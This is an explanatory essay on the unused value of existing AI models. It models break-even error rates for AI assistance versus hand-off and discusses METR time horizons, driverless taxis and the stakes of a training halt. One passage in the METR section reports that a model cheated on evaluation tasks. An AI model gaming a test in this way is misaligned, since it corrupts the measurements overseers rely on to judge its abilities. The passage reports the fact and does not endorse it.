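# Reliability thresholds and the size of the unused AI capability backlog

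## The claim that today's AI holds a large backlog of unused value

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce writing, computer code and other output on request. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, AI companies have released more capable models every few months. Hundreds of millions of people use them, but the companies say many still ask for little more than answers to questions and short pieces of writing. The companies and many commentators conclude that existing models could do far more useful work than people ask of them.

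The backlog is the value that existing AI models could add, at their present reliability, if people and firms used them fully. The industry calls it the "capability overhang". A model that gets a job right most of the time may still not be worth using for it, so the backlog excludes uses that would be worthwhile only if the model made fewer mistakes.

The size of the backlog now matters to policy because governments, companies and campaigners are arguing over whether to slow or stop the training of more capable models. How much people would lose from a stop depends partly on how much unused value the existing models hold.

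### Two other meanings of "overhang"

A compute overhang is a stock of spare computing power. If training stopped for some years while factories kept making chips, whoever resumed training could immediately build a much larger model, and some people fear this would cause a sudden jump in capability. The backlog is separate from this concern because it includes only the unused value of models that already exist.

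An elicitation overhang consists of skills that a model has but that nobody has yet drawn out, by prompting or other means. It is harder to separate from the backlog because these skills are often drawn out by scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) recalls his earlier argument that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly became more useful in late 2025 because of changes to its scaffolding, not because of the model release alone. The backlog includes skills that existing scaffolding reliably brings out, wherever people could profit from them but do not, and for now excludes skills that depend on software nobody has written.

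### The basic terms, in one job

Suppose a podcast producer asks an AI model to turn 20 rough speech-recognition transcripts into readable text, and three come back with a passage missing or a speaker's meaning changed. The error rate, the share of attempts whose result is not acceptable, is 15%. This rate depends on the producer's standard as well as on the model, so someone who only wants searchable text might accept all 20.

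In a hand-off, the producer publishes the model's transcripts without anyone checking each one, and roughly one in seven goes out wrong. In assistance, an editor compares each transcript with the recording and corrects it, or has the model do only the punctuation. Assistance catches most of the errors, but the editor's time costs money, and the model saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the job by hand.

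Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to more users and its deeper use by those who already have it. Other podcasters might adopt the same model, or this producer might run it on ten years of old episodes. Neither would make the model more accurate. Whether either is worthwhile depends on the break-even error rate, the level below which using AI for the task costs less than the alternative, including the cost of errors and checking.

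### The claim as its holders state it

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a longer report published three days later, says that "Most countries are still operating far short of what today's AI systems make possible." Its evidence comes largely from ChatGPT usage, where a heavy user draws on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as a typical user.

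The definition of the overhang changed within those few days. The longer report defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's programme for governments, defines it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Heavy and light users would differ at any level of reliability, and that difference alone does not show that light users are losing money as a result.

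Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made this case to businesses in a post after the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, reported in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026). She described a mismatch between powerful models and the shallow way most organisations use them. The finance leaders she met at Davos were convinced that AI is inevitable, she wrote, but deployment depends on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems: "this is a change-management challenge, not a belief gap." Return on investment does not fit that description well, because a finance director may decline a tool whose mistakes cost too much, and better management would not change that calculation.

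Others share Friar's view. Her colleague Simo writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, Microsoft has joined OpenAI in treating users, rather than models, as the bottleneck. Both companies sell AI and have an obvious interest in that diagnosis. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, has no models to sell. In June 2026 he made the version of the claim most relevant to a stop in training, saying that large changes to work and society are coming even if AI development stops.

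### The opposing claim: the models are not good enough

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, rejects this account. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that large firms had held back because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were "too stodgy". He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model better than almost anything else. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

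He found that models lacked the capacity to learn on the job. A new editor also gets a host's preferences wrong, but notices, remembers and improves over the following months. A model can pick up some of those preferences within a session, but loses them when the session ends. The editor's error rate therefore falls with experience, while the model's stays about where it was on the first day.

Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel that white-collar jobs should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Patel disagreed, estimating that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls blaming the slow spread of technology a "cope" for missing capabilities, since firms hire capable human workers all the time.

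Patel and Bricken disagree less than they seem to. Patel's figure is an upper limit, and losing even half that many office jobs would be a very large change to work. Bricken argues that data on each white-collar task would be easy to collect, and that the companies would then use it to train existing models further. Whether this counts as "progress" depends on how the word is defined, and any proposal to stop training raises the same ambiguity.

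In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shares his doubt that mass white-collar automation would follow without further AI progress, but thinks Patel has the wrong explanation for most tasks. Greenblatt thinks models fail more often because they get confused or work badly over many steps than because they cannot learn on the job. For the podcast tasks, he suspects that some simple extra training on examples would fix the problem, and that nobody has packaged this as an easy feature. If Greenblatt is right, Patel's best-known example partly reflects a missing product. Both were judging the models of mid-2025, and a score of five out of ten for those is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

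### Three parts of the apparent backlog

The work that AI seems able to do but is not doing has at least three parts, which need different remedies. Much of this dispute comes from treating them as one quantity.

Unadopted uses would be worthwhile now, at present error rates, but people have not taken them up. People may not know about these uses, may lack access or training, or may work for an organisation with disorganised data. Only these uses belong to the backlog in the strict sense, because wider adoption alone would realise their value. OpenAI's longer report describes one adopter, Fleurique Franke, a Dutch general practitioner with about 4,300 patients. She has ChatGPT draft replies based on national guidelines, then reviews and personalises each one, which saves an estimated third of her time. If other doctors could do the same but have not, the time they could save is part of the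 backlog.

Error-limited uses are jobs that a model can do, but not reliably enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm from its failures. Sending AI-drafted replies to patients without a doctor reading them might be one. The same task can therefore be an unadopted use when the model assists a person and an error-limited use when the model works alone. This matters for the industry's claim because OpenAI urges countries to move from asking questions to "delegating tasks", while the doctor in its own example still reads everything.

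Test-only uses are those that look possible from test scores but have little other evidence to support them. A test usually supplies the instructions and relevant files and requires one finished product, while a job may involve finding out what the client wants, remembering last month's decision and noticing that a file is out of date. A model could therefore score very well at tidying single passages of transcript and still be poor at editing a podcast.

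OpenAI's own test, GDPval, has 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 performed at the level of industry experts on about 70% of them, and cites this as proof that AI can "reliably solve a meaningful share" of common knowledge work. But if expert level is the standard, the same result means an error rate of about 30%. Some of the tasks would be worth giving to AI at that error rate if a person checked the work, others would have to wait for fewer errors, and for some the test may leave out the hard part of the job. Because the score doesn't separate these groups, it is poor evidence for the size of the backlog, though it is good evidence that the models are capable.

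### Why the split matters for a halt

A halt means an agreed stop to training more capable frontier models, the most advanced in the field, while existing models stay in use. The idea is no longer remote. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Anthropic's chief executive wants a slower pace but not a stop. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because AI has great benefits. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

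Uses that are possible today but not yet adopted need no new model, so they would remain available if AI training halted. If they make up most of the unused value, the world could stop training and still collect much of the near-term gain. Uses held back by model errors would mostly have to wait until training resumed, and the more value they hold, the more the world would lose in each year of a halt. Uses supported only by test results call for abilities that existing models may not have, so anyone who counts them as backlog will underestimate the value lost in a halt.

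Both positions appear in one online exchange. Matthew Barnett, in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, argues that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more, so stopping AI would eventually mean shutting off "the source of nearly all growth". He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. A reader replied that even if basic AI intelligence stopped rising at 2027 levels, growth would still accelerate to comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses. Neither offers a calculation. They could both be right, because Barnett's argument is about AI's eventual effect on growth, while the reader's is about what the models of the next year or so could do with time.

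Official and academic sources lean towards one side or the other without measuring the balance. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that new ways of integrating AI systems could still bring gains if progress slowed significantly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that broad restrictions would forgo potential benefits, which is why most such proposals plan for the agreement to end. RAND, the American research institute, has modelled something close to the difference between handing work over to AI and using AI as an assistant. In its simulations for 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limits AI to assistive tools. Those scenarios extend to superintelligence, so the figure is not an estimate for existing models, but it does suggest how much could depend on whether AI becomes reliable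 enough to work unchecked.

The terms of a halt also matter, because error rates can fall without a new frontier model. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a loose halt that still lets teams retrain existing models with perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power, improve the scaffolding and reorganise companies around the result. Many uses now held back by errors might become worthwhile under those rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms that limit research as well as large training runs but exempt safe, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. Guthmann had seen no great analysis of how much benefit would be lost under even the loose version.

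A halt might also speed up diffusion. The reader who answered Barnett observes that robot makers have reason to put off choosing a design for mass production while general-purpose AI improves so fast. Any firm that expects a better model within months has a similar reason to wait. Thompson opposes slowing down but thinks slower progress at the frontier would suit the AI companies, because it would give them time to work through the overhang that their pace has created.

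## How the cost of errors and of checking sets a break-even error rate

The podcast producer can have a transcript tidied by hand, have it tidied with AI assistance, or hand it off to the AI. The cheapest option depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, and we can calculate the error rates at which it changes.

### The formula for one task

Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of having AI do it, k the checking cost, e the AI's error rate, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that people never make mistakes, that checking catches every AI error, and that a person redoes each failed result from scratch. The average costs per task are then:

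- by hand: h
- assistance (AI with checking): a + k + eh
- hand-off (AI without checking): a + eL

Suppose a person charges $20 for a transcript, the AI costs $1, and checking its transcript takes $8 of an editor's time. If the person redoes every transcript the AI gets wrong, using the AI costs an average of $9 plus $20 times the error rate, which is less than $20 as long as the error rate is below 55%. In general, using the AI saves money when e < 1 − (a + k)/h, where e is the error rate, a is the cost of the AI, k is the cost of checking, and h is the cost of having a person do the work. Because checking is much cheaper than transcribing, the AI can be wrong half the time and still save the producer an average of a dollar per transcript.

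The test for hand-off is stricter. Hand-off beats assistance when e < k/(L − h). If an uncaught error costs the podcast $100 in corrections and apologies, the AI must be wrong less than 10% of the time. For a court hearing transcript where an uncaught error costs $5,000, the limit is about 0.16%, or one transcript in 620. The limit is about 60 times stricter for the same AI doing the same work, solely because an uncaught error costs more.

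The price of the AI doesn't affect the break-even error rate for hand-off, because the producer pays it whether or not the output is checked. It does affect assistance, where free AI would raise the break-even from 55% to 60%. If a check cost $4 instead of $8, the break-even would rise to 75% for assistance but fall to 5% for hand-off of the podcast transcripts.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the cost of errors, L, explained much of where AI agents were and weren't working. He found research tools more useful than shopping agents because a research tool only writes a report, while a shopping agent takes actions that cost money when they go wrong.

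Some work would go undone without AI. If a tidy transcript is worth only $5 to the producer, nobody will pay $20 for one, or $9 for AI with a check. Only handing the work to AI without a check can be worth the money, and if each error costs $100, the error rate must be below 4%. Counts of existing jobs leave out this kind of work.

### Adoption can jump where value does not

If the AI's error rate falls from 56% to 54%, the producer switches from doing every transcript by hand to having the AI draft all of them, but gains only 20 cents a transcript.

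The two options cost the same at the break-even error rate, so the saving starts from zero. The cost of human work does fall suddenly there, but at a break-even rate of 55% it falls only from $20 to $19 per transcript, because the editor still checks everything and redoes more than half.

The drop in human work is much larger where hand-off replaces assistance. With a $100 loss per failure and an error rate of 10%, assistance requires $10 of human work per transcript, $8 for the check and $2 for redoing failures. Hand-off requires none but adds $10 of expected damage, so either method saves the producer $9 compared with doing the transcript by hand. An editor could therefore lose this work suddenly while the producer's total costs hardly changed.

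Each further improvement is worth more after the switch from assistance to hand-off. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point saves 20 cents per transcript under assistance and $1 under hand-off. The difference is much larger for the court transcripts. Cutting their error rate from 55% to 0.16% is worth about $11 per transcript, and removing the last 0.16% is worth another $8. The value rises continuously, but so steeply at the end that it could look like a jump.

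A firm's savings can also jump if it adopts AI late. If the AI's error rate on podcast transcripts fell to 12% some time ago and the producer only now starts using it, the saving goes from nothing to $8.60 per transcript. Until then, that $8.60 was part of the backlog. A perfect AI would save $19, but the producer can't get the remaining $10.40 until the error rate falls further, however well it organises the work.

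Tasks across an economy have different values of h, k and L, so their break-even error rates are spread out. A steady fall in errors would produce many small switches at different times. A sudden change in total employment would need either a sudden fall in errors or a large group of tasks with very similar costs.

### Ship first, then shop

In *How AI Could Change Amazon*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) illustrate the jump with a thought experiment. They start from Amazon's existing model, in which customers shop and then Amazon ships. Its AI recommends products, and the three economists estimated that they bought about one in 20 of the items it suggested to them. They then imagine the recommendations becoming steadily more accurate. At some point, Amazon would do better to send people goods before they order and let them return what they don't want.

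This hand-off can tolerate a very high error rate because a wrong parcel costs Amazon only the return. Suppose Amazon earns $10 on each parcel a customer keeps and loses $5 on each return. Ignoring sales it would have made anyway, shipping first is profitable if fewer than 67% of parcels come back. If Amazon built a cheap collection service that cut the loss per return to $2, the break-even return rate would rise to 83%. A company can therefore raise its break-even error rate by making mistakes cheaper, without waiting for better AI.

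Agrawal and colleagues use the story to argue that better prediction can change a company's strategy. They are right that the change would be abrupt, but the profit would grow gradually. At a return rate of 66%, Amazon would make only 10 cents a parcel from a complete reorganisation of its business. They also suggest that a company might start before its error rate reaches break-even and accept losses for a while, because early shipments would bring in data that would improve its predictions.

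### When the middle zone disappears

With the numbers used so far, assistance becomes worthwhile at a much higher error rate than hand-off does. Assistance is the best choice at error rates between 10% and 55% for the podcast and between 0.16% and 55% for the court. These ranges are wide because checking costs much less than doing the work.

The zone shrinks as checking gets more expensive, and disappears when k reaches (h − a)(1 − h/L). That is $15.20 for the podcast, about three-quarters of the cost of doing the transcript by hand, and $18.92 for the court, nearly the full cost. Above that level, assistance is never the cheapest option. The podcast producer works by hand until the error rate falls to 19%, then switches directly to unchecked AI transcripts. The court does the same at 0.38%.

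Translation into a language the buyer can't read is a plausible example, and so is a long analysis whose checker has to redo the reasoning. AI could get better at such tasks for years without changing how people do them. These tasks best support the view that errors, rather than slow adoption, explain low use. Proofs and code that a computer can check almost for free are at the other extreme.

The middle zone can also disappear when checking takes little effort, if people use the AI's advice badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when they both rely on the same information. For example, a doctor reads a test result, sees that the AI agrees, and becomes too confident, although the AI used the same test. If the doctor and the AI share little information,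 the best arrangement shifts smoothly from the doctor with AI to the AI alone as the AI improves. If they share most of it, the doctor with AI is always worse than at least one of them working alone, so the best arrangement switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. This result depends on people continuing to make the mistake, which training could reduce.

### People make mistakes and checkers miss them

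The typist the court would otherwise use also makes errors. Suppose people get 1% of transcripts wrong. At a $5,000 loss per error, doing a transcript by hand then costs $70, including $50 in expected damage. If q is the human error rate, hand-off beats doing the work by hand when e < q + (h − a)/L. This raises the court's break-even error rate from 0.38% to 1.38%. As L grows, (h − a)/L approaches zero, so for very costly errors the AI has to be about as reliable as the person it replaces.

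Imperfect checking pulls the other way. Suppose the editor misses one AI error in five, and people still get 1% of their own transcripts wrong:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Assumptions | Assistance beats doing it by hand below | Hand-off beats assistance below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | no human errors, perfect checks | 55% | 10% |
| $100 | 1% human errors, checks miss 20% | 33% | 13% |
| $5,000 | no human errors, perfect checks | 55% | 0.16% |
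| $5,000 | 1% human errors, checks miss 20% | 5.8% | 0.20% |

This conclusion still holds when errors are minor. When they are serious, assistance loses most of the range in which it is useful. If the AI gets 10% of court transcripts wrong and the checker misses 20% of those, one transcript in 50 would still be bad, twice the rate for a human typist. Human checking is therefore much less reassuring for tasks where mistakes are serious, which are the tasks where people most often offer it as a reassurance.

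### Who decides how much to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contains the closest published match to this formula. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, and more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker's best choice switches abruptly between manual work, checked AI work and unchecked AI work, and a tiny difference in skill at checking can decide which is best. The paper proves that this abrupt switching does not depend on the particular curves chosen, because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work given to AI, so the best share is almost always none or all.

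They also separate the worker's loss from the employer's. Suppose an uncaught error costs the court's transcription firm $5,000 but costs the editor only the equivalent of $100. When the AI is wrong 12% of the time, the editor still prefers to check, and each transcript costs the firm $11.40. If the AI's error rate then falls to 9%, the editor does better by not checking, and the firm's expected cost per transcript rises to $451. The firm is far worse off with the better AI, even though nobody has acted irrationally. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where higher AI quality can lead some workers to delegate too much.

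In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and data grow, while the cost of checking stays tied to human time. In their model, the cost of checking is the expert's wage times the delay before the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. That delay can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment. They call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms gain from deploying AI there without checks because other people bear part of the loss, so the L in a firm's calculation is smaller than the L society would use.

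Their account fits early adoption well, since people can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. But they count unchecked AI work as worthless, which is too harsh. With a 1% error rate and a $100 loss per error, handing off a task costs $2 on average, compared with $20 by hand. That saves $18 per task even if nobody reads each transcript. People need evidence that the error rate is 1%, but they can get it by checking a sample.

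Checking cost also changes with the workload. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models human reviewers as a fixed team with a queue, like a bank's fraud investigators. Each case sent for review delays every case behind it, so a check costs more as the queue grows, and the best policy is to let the AI decide riskier cases when the team is busy. The AI's error rate can also drift upwards when conditions change, and the bank then needs more checks just as the queue is filling up. If workload and drift are high enough together, no policy can meet the safety standard without the backlog growing indefinitely. An average of $8 per check that is fair for a quiet week may therefore be much too low for a week when the AI starts failing.

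### Paying for more accuracy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed error rate, but a firm can often reduce the AI's errors, for example by training an existing model further on its own data. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) reason that each step towards perfect accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may do best to stop early and leave the rest of the task to people. They call this partial automation and argue that it is often the cheapest permanent arrangement as well as a stage on the way to full automation.

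In their theory, human work declines smoothly as accuracy rises. They assume that a person's time on a task is proportional to the uncertainty the AI leaves behind. For example, if the AI narrows 50 possible diagnoses to three, the radiologist has less to decide. They support this partly with experiments on how quickly people choose between options, which are weak evidence about longer tasks. A radiologist who has to study the whole scan anyway saves little time, so the cost is closer to a fixed k. Their theory also leaves out the cost of an uncaught error and treats the accuracy that experts say a job needs as a fixed requirement.

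They apply the theory to 420 American work tasks that involve looking at things, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. The result depends heavily on how many firms share one AI system:

| Share of pay for these visual tasks | Each firm builds its own system | One system serves the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Worth automating fully | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Worth automating partly | 8.4% | 3.8% |
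| Not worth automating | 89.2% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will last, but the table supports this only if firms build separate systems. When all firms share the development cost, the middle zone nearly disappears. AI companies already sell language models to millions of customers, so office work may be nearer the right-hand column, although each firm must still pay to adapt a model to its own documents and rules. The sums are also smaller than the percentages suggest, since even with full sharing, the automated visual work accounts for under 4% of all US pay.

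The complexity of the task also matters. When firms within an industry share a system, computer vision could take over 24% of an airport security screener's working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because screeners sort images into a few categories. For zoologists, who must distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal, it could take over 6%, all through partial automation.

### Proving that the error rate is low enough

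A break-even rate is only useful to someone who knows the AI's actual error rate. For the court transcripts, the break-even rate is 0.16%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that, a firm would need about 1,900 checks in a row without an error, which would cost about $15,000. An AI with a true error rate of 0.1%, comfortably below the break-even rate, would pass this test only about one time in seven.

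Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, calculate how many expert checks a firm needs before it can stop checking. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is the gap between the AI's true error rate and the rate the firm will tolerate. In their simulations, with a 10% tolerance, a margin of five percentage points required 600 checks and a margin of one point required 16,300. They also prove that no method of choosing what to check can avoid this inverse-square growth.

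They tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. One model answered, a stronger one scored the answer and sent back comments, and the two could repeat this for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth, still short of the required 95%, so the firm had to find a subset of answers it could trust. Releasing answers that had received high scores several rounds in a row covered 77% to 87% of the questions, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of those answers were wrong. Releasing only answers with the top score lowered the error rate to about 1.2% but covered only a quarter of the questions.

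That rule was available from the start, but the firm lacked the evidence to approve it. With 1,000 expert checks, the method approved it in 3 of 30 trials, so the AI handled an average of 2.5% of questions. With 5,000 checks, the average rose to 24%, although the AI itself had not improved. On a harder set of questions, the same rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, well below the 5% limit, but 800 checks were too few for the method to approve it even once.

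Part of the backlog therefore consists of tasks that would be worth handing to AI today, but nobody yet has the evidence to justify doing so. Wider use could move some of these tasks to AI without a new model. A firm that already uses AI and checks its work collects the evidence as it goes, and one with thousands of similar tasks a month could soon have enough. A firm with 300 a year may never collect enough on its own, and each change of model puts the old evidence in doubt.

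### Driverless taxis

Errors in driving can kill, and checking a self-driving taxi means having someone in the driver's seat, ready to take over at any moment. That person costs about as much as an ordinary driver, so a taxi with both a computer and a supervisor costs more to run than a taxi with a driver. There is therefore no middle zone in which a supervised self-driving taxi makes business sense, and the company has to be able to remove the supervisor before the business is worth running.

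Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, still starts with a specialist in the car as a way to gather evidence. It then removes the specialist and carries only its own employees before opening to the public. In early July 2026 it was about to start driving without specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By September 2 it was open to the public in three of those cities, which brought the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

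Waymo reports that over more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% corresponds to 841 crashes avoided, which implies roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. Waymo produces these figures itself, but it reports its crashes to federal authorities, and its safety research has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026).

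Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. There is less evidence on deaths than on injuries. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few expected deaths, it is hard to establish that Waymo's rate is different.

On cost alone, a company might have accepted far more crashes than Waymo has. Suppose that removing the driver saves $1 a mile and that an injury crash costs $200,000 on average. By the formula, the company would break even at five more injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. Waymo's rate is far below the human one, and a likely reason is that a bad crash can end the whole business. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian,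 and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the taxi service.

Even a large safety advantage has not led to a sudden takeover of the taxi trade. Waymo automates driving one city and one type of road at a time, much as the firm in Cho and Sun's test released one class of answers. In Dallas, it opened to everyone in August before it had finished testing on freeways. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

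The value of driverless rides is also growing more slowly than their number. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and its highest monthly total there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Those miles earn no fares, so moving empty cars uses up part of what Waymo saves on drivers.

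## How errors multiply in long tasks and linked jobs

Tidying one transcript is a short job, but producing a whole podcast episode might take a hundred steps for an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. If every step has to go right, and each has a 99% chance of doing so regardless of what happened before it, the chance that the whole episode comes out right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

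That improvement would be hard to notice in single steps, but it reduces the error rate for the episode from 63% to just under 10%. If the break-even rates for the podcast transcripts also applied to episodes, the producer would go straight from doing the work by hand to handing it off without checks. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects a mistake, although real agents often correct theirs.

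### Measuring tasks by human time

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes over it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. They had experienced professionals attempt most of them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, they fitted a curve to the results:

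success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Both horizons measure difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

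OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months over that period. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives about 129 days for the period since 2023. It lists these horizons for models released in 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
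|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

Newer models do better. In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is down to 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still five or six times shorter, GPT-6 Astra would succeed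 four times in five on tasks that take a person about seven hours.

### How far to trust the horizons

The intervals in the table are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for those models take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any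 single value.

Cheating also distorts estimates of time horizons. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

The tasks are also easier to hand over than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they come with complete instructions and a success criterion that software can check, and that the human times are for someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the software's maintainers did, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the software well.

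Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from other test scores, which may account for some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Models' weak judgement is another likely cause. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

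### A constant risk of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length. In the model of Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has come. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

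T50, the 50% horizon, works as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right therefore has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

Setting the formula equal to any other success rate p and taking logarithms gives t/T50 = ln p / ln 0.5, where t is the horizon at that rate. For 80%, the ratio is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32. For 99%, it is 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth. A model with a 10-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80% and about 9 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

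The same formula turns the break-even error rates for transcripts into limits on task length. Suppose that the cost of doing the work, of checking it and of an uncaught error all grow in proportion to the task, so that the break-even rates stay the same. For a model with a 10-hour horizon, the limits would be:

| Use | Break-even error rate | Longest worthwhile task |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance, with checks | 55% | 11.5 hours |
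| Hand-off, podcast-sized losses | 10% | 1.5 hours |
| Hand-off, court-sized losses | 0.16% | 83 seconds |

The same model could therefore be reliable enough to draft more than a day's work for someone who checks it, but not reliable enough to do two minutes of high-stakes work alone. Of the arguments from compounding, this one best supports the view that errors limit the backlog.

In Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this lag at about four years, using the seven-month doubling time. With a doubling time of 129 days, it is a little over two years.

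### How well the model has fitted

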